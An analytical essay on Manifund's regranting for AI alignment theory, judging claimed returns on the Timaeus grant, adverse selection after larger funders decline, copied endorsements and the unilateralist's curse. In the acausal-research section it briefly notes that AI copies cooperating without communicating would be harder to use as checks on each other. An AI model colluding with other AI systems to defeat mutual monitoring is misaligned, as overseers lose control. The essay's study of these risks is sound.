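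The amount also depends on how much the funder has to give, and Coefficient Giving was giving far more in 2026 than in 2024. A group whose work had not improved might have raised several times as much in 2026 because it asked later. Resolution also argued for its grant partly by saying that AI systems could now make real progress on theory, which has little to do with what Hoogland's team did in 2023.

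Later funders are not fully independent judges either. Jake Mendel, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker, co-wrote the paper on transitions in the toy model of superposition. It is unclear whether he had any part in the grants to Timaeus or Resolution, but the field is so small that the people who can judge the research have often helped produce it.

A selective funder gave Timaeus $3.5 million after two years of results, which suggests that informed people thought the work was worth continuing. Most of the theory projects from 2023 have no comparable evidence in their favor. The grant doesn't show that Timaeus's work was worth $3.5 million, let alone $32 million.

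Manifund also chose Timaeus as an example after seeing how its grants turned out. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) lists Timaeus first, with its 53-fold figure, among six successes that Manifund's staff chose with the help of an AI assistant's retrospective ranking. Manifund says its regrantors had backed 201 projects by mid-2026. If each project had a 1% chance of joining something huge for reasons unrelated to the regrantor's judgement, the chance of at least one such success would be 87%.

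Manifund selected its best grant and the method of valuing it at the same time. A donor deciding whether to fund the next group of regrantors would learn more from a measure that Manifund had chosen in 2023 and applied to all 201 projects. Judging a fund by its best grant can be fair, since investors in start-ups expect most of their bets to fail, and if one success really repaid the whole fund, it wouldn't matter that somebody identified it afterwards.

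One reader of the start-up calculation suggested a more modest way to reward early funders. If a small funder gives $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gives $500,000, the project could use $50,000 of the larger grant to repay the small funder. Small funders would then have a reason to support projects that a large funder was likely to fund anyway, as direct grantors do at Lightcone Commons. Under this scheme, Manifund's regrantors would have got back $143,200 to spend on other projects. That is far less than $7.6 million, but calculating it doesn't require an estimate of what Timaeus was worth.

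### Starting a few months earlier

Hoogland makes a smaller claim for the grant. Richardson quotes him as saying that it was the first funding the team received for research and let it "start months earlier than we otherwise would have". This fits the dates, since the regrantors' money came in August 2023 and SFF's grant followed that autumn. Hoogland has a reason to speak well of a funder, but he is also in the best position to know what his team would have done without the money.

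Timaeus raised $800,000 from October 2023, which had to last about 15 months, or about $53,000 a month. If the regrants moved everything forward by three months, then by any later date Timaeus had done three more months of work. At the 2024 rate, that is about $160,000 of research for a grant of $143,200. This is a respectable outcome, but about a fiftieth of what Manifund claims.

Manifund thinks three months could be worth far more. It cites *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. But a head start gained in 2023 would matter then only if it lasted that long. Resolution could grow when it did because Coefficient Giving had more money and AI had become better at mathematics, and both would have happened on the same dates even if Timaeus had started in November.

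Besides saving time, the grant may have helped Timaeus raise more money. Hoogland is "pretty sure" that the regrantors' public backing played a significant role in later funding from SFF and others, a view that also appears in *Manifund 2025 Regrants*. The team had applied to SFF before the regrants came through, so SFF would have considered it anyway, but the evaluators may have given more after seeing who else was involved.

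The largest possible benefit of the regrants is that Timaeus might never have existed without them. Manifund credits the regrantors with about 24% of everything Timaeus later raised, because they supplied that share of its money in 2023. That figure would be about right as an estimate of their counterfactual effect if the group had a one-in-four chance of never getting started without them. Such a chance is not absurd, since researchers without salaries take other jobs. But the team had already held a summit and published an agenda, Murfet had a university post, and two other funders were considering its applications. Richardson, writing for Manifund, thought it "probable" that Timaeus would have got its later funding regardless.

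## Had larger funders declined these projects, and should that count against them?

Larger funders eventually funded Timaeus. With other theory projects, a donor might worry that small funders can fund them only because larger funders have already declined. Economists call this adverse selection, where the options left for a late chooser are worse than average because earlier choosers took the good ones.

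The worry is justified only if larger funders looked at these projects and turned them down. There is little sign that they did.

### What is known about each project

A larger funder that isn't paying for a project may have refused it after a review, may never have received an application, or may still be deciding. Sometimes it is already paying for part of the work. Manifund asks applicants what other funding they have. Their answers, the regrantors' comments and SFF's grant table give a partial picture:

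| Project | Other funding at the time | Refusal by a larger funder |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, 2023 | None yet, but had applied to Lightspeed and SFF | None known |
| Disempowerment paper, 2023 | One PhD salary | None known |
| Orthogonal, 2023 | Founder had LTFF money | None known |
| PIBBSS, 2024 | A large budget, including money from SFF | None known |
| Virtue-ethical rationality, 2025 | Unclear | Yes, according to Leech |
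| Acausal research, 2025 | Was applying elsewhere | Good Ventures did not fund the subject |
| Standalone world-models, 2025 | Apparently some | None known |

Grietzer's work on virtue ethics is the only one of these projects that a regrantor described as rejected. Leech did not say who had rejected it, and he attributed the rejections partly to theory being out of fashion.

Timaeus was still waiting for answers from other funders. Its Manifund proposal mentions requests to Lightspeed and SFF, both for a broader project, but no application to Open Philanthropy. Kidd wrote that Open Philanthropy and SFF seemed "more reluctant (or at least slower)" to fund Timaeus than Manifund or Lightspeed. SFF was indeed slower, and recommended a large grant that autumn. Lightspeed came closest to refusing when it left Timaeus out of its first tranche.

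The acausal project is harder to classify. Larsen first wrote that Open Philanthropy didn't fund this type of work. He then corrected himself, saying that Good Ventures didn't fund it but Open Philanthropy might still recommend it to other donors, who had much less money. That decision was about the subject, so it isn't evidence about this team. The team planned to base the work at Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving has since funded generously for other research.

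Larsen also expected most grantmakers to find Ruthenis's world-models hard to assess, so he doubted that the usual sources would pay enough. He was making a prediction and did not report that any funder had refused. Ruthenis wrote in *Research Agenda* of wanting to "diversify my funding sources", which suggests that Ruthenis already had some funding.

Less is known about Lightspeed's theorists. Leake, Orthogonal's founder, mentioned LTFF funding when announcing the organization, so at least one established funder had already said yes. It is unclear whether Hebbar, Payor, Jha or Fox applied anywhere else. All four have a zero in the column for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own round, but so does every other Lightspeed entry that begins with a person's surname, about 50 in all. SFF is unlikely to have reviewed and rejected all of these people, and most of them probably never applied.

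### Silence from a funder

Even applicants often didn't know where they stood. In a comment on the Long-Term Future Fund's (2023) post about its recent grants, one person who had applied at the end of April reported receiving neither a rejection nor a notice that the application was on hold. The fund was then holding back about 40% of the grants that met its standard. This application could have been above the standard, below it or still in the queue, and a regrantor who asked about funding from the fund would have learned only that there was no grant.

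A rejection from Open Philanthropy also no longer means what it once did. A commenter in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main donor, used to approve almost everything Open Philanthropy recommended. If Open Philanthropy didn't recommend a grant, one could roughly assume that most of its staff thought other grants were better value. The commenter said this no longer holds because the relationship between the two organisations has changed. Staff may now like a project that Good Ventures will not fund.

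A refusal can even be a good sign, because a funder may turn down a project that looks strong enough to get money elsewhere. A reader of Manifund's article on Timaeus recalled that some SFF evaluators were less willing to fund a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to pay.

### How much should a refusal count?

Suppose 1,000 theorists apply for grants, and 100 of their projects are good enough to deserve one. A large funder accepts 80% of the good projects and 20% of the bad ones. It refuses 20 good projects and 720 bad ones, so a refused project has a 2.7% chance of being good.

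An equally reliable regrantor now judges the 740 refused projects independently, and accepts 16 of the good ones and 144 of the bad ones. This means 10% of the accepted projects are good, the same share as in the original pool, so the regrantor's acceptance exactly offsets the funder's refusal.

If the large funder never reviewed the projects, each has a 10% chance of being good before the regrantor reviews it. The regrantor then accepts 80 good projects and 180 bad ones, so an accepted project has about a 31% chance of being good.

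Two other kinds of rejection are common in alignment theory. The funder may be nearly guessing, like the evaluator in the earlier example who accepted 60% of useful theory proposals and 40% of the others. Or it may have liked the project but run out of money, as the LTFF did in 2023.

| What the large funder did | Chance that the project is good | After a regrantor's yes |
|---|---|---|
| Refused it | 2.7% | 10% |
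| Refused it, but was nearly guessing | 6.9% | 23% |
| Never looked | 10% | 31% |
| Liked it, but had no money | 31% | 64% |

The last figure is too high for the LTFF, because the grants it held back were the weakest of those it liked. Still, an applicant in any of these four positions could truthfully tell a regrantor that they had no money from the large funders.

If bad projects are worth nothing, funding a project with a 10% chance of being good is worthwhile only if a good project would be worth at least ten times its cost. With a 31% chance, it would have to be worth a little over three times its cost. A regrantor should therefore demand a much bigger possible payoff when a competent reviewer has refused a project, but the refusal doesn't rule the grant out.

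Larsen counted the lack of Open Philanthropy support in the acausal project's favour because it made the work more neglected. That is reasonable if Good Ventures avoided the subject for reasons unrelated to its promise. If Good Ventures had good reasons to think the whole subject unpromising, the starting figure should be below 10%. If it were 3%, a regrantor's yes would raise the chance to only 11%.

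### Friends and borrowed opinions

These calculations assume that the regrantor is as reliable as the large funder. Knowing the applicant can make a regrantor more or less reliable.

A mentor who has supervised someone for months might accept 90% of the good projects and only 10% of the bad ones. This mentor's approval raises the chance that a refused project is good from 2.7% to 20%, and the chance that an unreviewed one is good from 10% to 50%. A friend who wants to help might accept 90% of the good projects but also 60% of the bad ones, so the friend's approval raises those chances to only 4% for the refused project and 14% for the unreviewed one. An outsider may not be able to tell which kind of endorsement they are reading. Manifund asks regrantors to disclose conflicts of interest, which helps, but somebody still has to give a disclosed friend's endorsement less weight.

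Several endorsements can also be worth little more than one if regrantors copy each other. If four regrantors, each as reliable as the large funder, independently said yes to an unreviewed project, its chance would rise from 10% to about 97%. If three of them copied the first, it would rise only to 31%, the same as after one yes. Even if the second regrantor copies the first only 70% of the time and otherwise judges independently, the second yes raises the chance from 31% to just 35%.

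Timaeus had four regrantors, and Manifund's accounts differ on who followed whom. In a 2023 update, Manifund described Weinberg as excited about the proposal and Hubinger as accepting her offer of matching money. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, from 2026, says that Hubinger went first and that Weinberg and Kidd gave because of his endorsement.

Kidd did have evidence of his own. Hoogland had impressed him as a MATS participant, and he had recently met Murfet at a conference. But he also cited Hubinger's support. Even after reading several of the team's posts and watching several talks, Kidd felt he didn't "entirely grasp the research direction". Abramovitch had said he couldn't judge the theory. So the four grants may reflect only one or two independent opinions about the mathematics.

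Gleave handled this well when he funded Timaeus in 2024. He wrote that he hadn't evaluated the research in depth and did not want others to defer to him about it. Another donor could then use his comment as evidence that the team was well run, without treating it as an endorsement of singular learning theory.

### How regrantors dealt with the problem

The clearest mention of adverse selection on Manifund is by Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In 2025 he gave $60,000 to a fellowship for people who blog about AI. He thought it had "fallen through the cracks of the existing funding ecosystem" and concluded that there was no adverse selection. On his view, the fellowship belongs in the table's row for projects that nobody had looked at. No regrantor seems to have made the same argument as explicitly for a theory grant.

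Kidd often asks applicants where else they have applied. He once told someone with a commercial idea, similar to existing services for detecting AI-made images and video, that it was so obviously useful he didn't know why they needed Manifund. He was surprised that several investment firms weren't interested. Asking where else someone has applied is useful for judging a product, because investors look for profitable ones, but much less informative about agent foundations research, which investors ignore whether it is good or bad.

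In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd explained that mainstream funders had moved towards applied research and that Manifund's regrantors were well placed to support more speculative work. A refusal is weaker evidence against a project when the funder has left the field, because it then turns down good and bad projects alike. But Kidd left it to PIBBSS to judge such research, so his grant was also weak evidence that the research was good.

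Abramovitch gave a different answer when he funded a small interpretability project by a researcher named Kunvar. He knew from many conversations that Kunvar was very smart, and doubted that this would be as obvious to others. If he was right, other funders' lack of interest was weak evidence against the project, because they didn't know the most important fact about it. But a regrantor who overrated a friend would write the same thing.

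Richardson took more seriously the possibility that a lack of other funding was a warning. Aschenbrenner had noted that Epoch AI had other funding, but not for the test he was supporting. Richardson wondered whether this meant Epoch's leaders and earlier funders valued the test less than Epoch's other work. He would have been happier if several regrantors had shared the cost, as they did with Timaeus, because that would have been further evidence that experts approved.

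Manifund's way of judging success, however, favors regrantors who fund a project first. In its 2026 appeal, Manifund is less excited about its regrants to Apollo Research because they came after $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. That earlier funding made Apollo a safer bet but left less for the regrantors to add. A regrantor who wants credit for being first has a reason to look for projects that nobody else has approved, including ones that others have examined and rejected.

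### When the most optimistic judge decides

Regranting has a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, even if no large funder has seen the project. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic person decides, and that person may also be the most mistaken.

Suppose three equally good judges look at a project that costs $40,000. The first thinks it is worth nothing, the second $20,000 and the third $90,000. The average of their estimates is less than $37,000, so the project probably isn't worth its price, but the third judge funds it anyway.

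The problem grows with the number of judges. Suppose a project is harmful, and each judge has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one:

| Who decides | Chance that the harmful project gets money |
|---|---|
| One judge | 10% |
| A majority of five | Less than 1% |
| Any one of five | 41% |
| Any one of 16 | 81% |

Manifund had 16 regrantors in 2023. The real risk was lower than 81%, because most regrantors never look at most proposals and those who do often share opinions.

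The same table also shows why someone might want regranting. If the harmful project is replaced with a good but obscure theory that each judge has a 10% chance of recognising, the 81% becomes the theory's chance of being funded. A majority vote would almost always reject it. SFF openly accepts this trade-off, saying its process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about.

SFF's late 2023 round gives a rough idea of how far individuals and groups can differ. Speculation grants, together with a $1 million grant that Tallinn made individually to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, exceeded what the evaluators later recommended by $2.51 million. The evaluators recommended $9.16 million in total. The Topos Institute, which does mathematical research, had received a $70,000 speculation grant, and the evaluators recommended $4,000. The individuals were clearly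 more generous, though not necessarily wrong, since the group may have been too cautious.

For most theory grants, the worst likely outcome is wasted money. If Larsen's $40,000 grant to Ruthenis produces nothing, the loss is that money and some of Ruthenis's time, no matter how many other funders would have refused. One success could outweigh many such losses, so it is often sensible to let the most optimistic funder decide.

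### Theory that could do harm

The unilateralist's curse matters more when a project could make AI systems more capable without making them safer. The loss can then be much larger than the grant, and the project still goes ahead if 15 funders refuse and a sixteenth pays.

Timaeus itself warned in its 2023 proposal that developmental interpretability could accidentally speed up AI capabilities. The team thought the risk was quite low for the next year but was less confident about the longer term, so it budgeted for someone to assess the risk. It declined to say publicly how the harm might happen. That was probably prudent, but it meant anyone relying on the public proposal had to trust the team's estimate of the risk.

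Regrantors also differ in how much they worry. Abramovitch complains in his profile that too many effective altruists "inflate the possibilities of downside risk" and so become too cautious. He may be right, but the regrantor who worries least is also the most likely to fund a project that really is dangerous. When he supported Apollo, he wondered why SFF and Open Philanthropy hadn't covered its whole budget, and guessed that they might be terrified of creating another company that accelerates AI. Their decision puzzled him more than it made him hesitate.

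The acausal project is the best test among the theory grants, because Larsen himself called the work "sign uncertain", meaning its success could be good or bad. The team's good references make careless mistakes less likely, but they do not show whether the goal is good.

Researchers could disagree about the goal. In Manifund's *Acausal safety*, the team acknowledged that AI companies might deliberately train their systems towards causal decision theory to make them easier to control. Presumably this is because copies of an AI that cooperate without communicating are harder to use as checks on one another. The team thought the two aims could be compatible with some care, for example if companies trained only certain systems this way. A researcher who works on controlling AI might have been less confident, but the grant did not need their agreement. Chen approved it for Manifund after skimming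 the team's earlier benchmark.

The project then moved towards making language models better at reasoning about questions with no answer key, and Anthropic showed interest in the resulting dataset. The team expects this to help safety research more than capabilities, which is plausible, but better reasoning is still a capability. The harm from one dataset is probably small, but the regrantors had approved a plan about decision theory, and Manifund's process gave nobody a second vote when the emphasis changed.

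A few easy habits would reduce both problems. Regrantors could publish their reasons when they decide against a project, as Abramovitch did for a TikTok channel about AI safety. He argued that students or people in poorer countries could achieve four or five times as much for the same money. The next regrantor to consider the channel could weigh that argument, but most projects that regrantors pass over get no comment.

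Ozzie, the commenter who preferred larger organisations, suggested a more formal process when Manifund announced its programme. He had served on the LTFF, liked its practice of averaging votes, and thought he made better grants as part of a team. He also proposed hiring one full-time person to gather information about applicants and share it with all the regrantors. That person could ask applicants which funders had already turned them down, and then ask those funders why.
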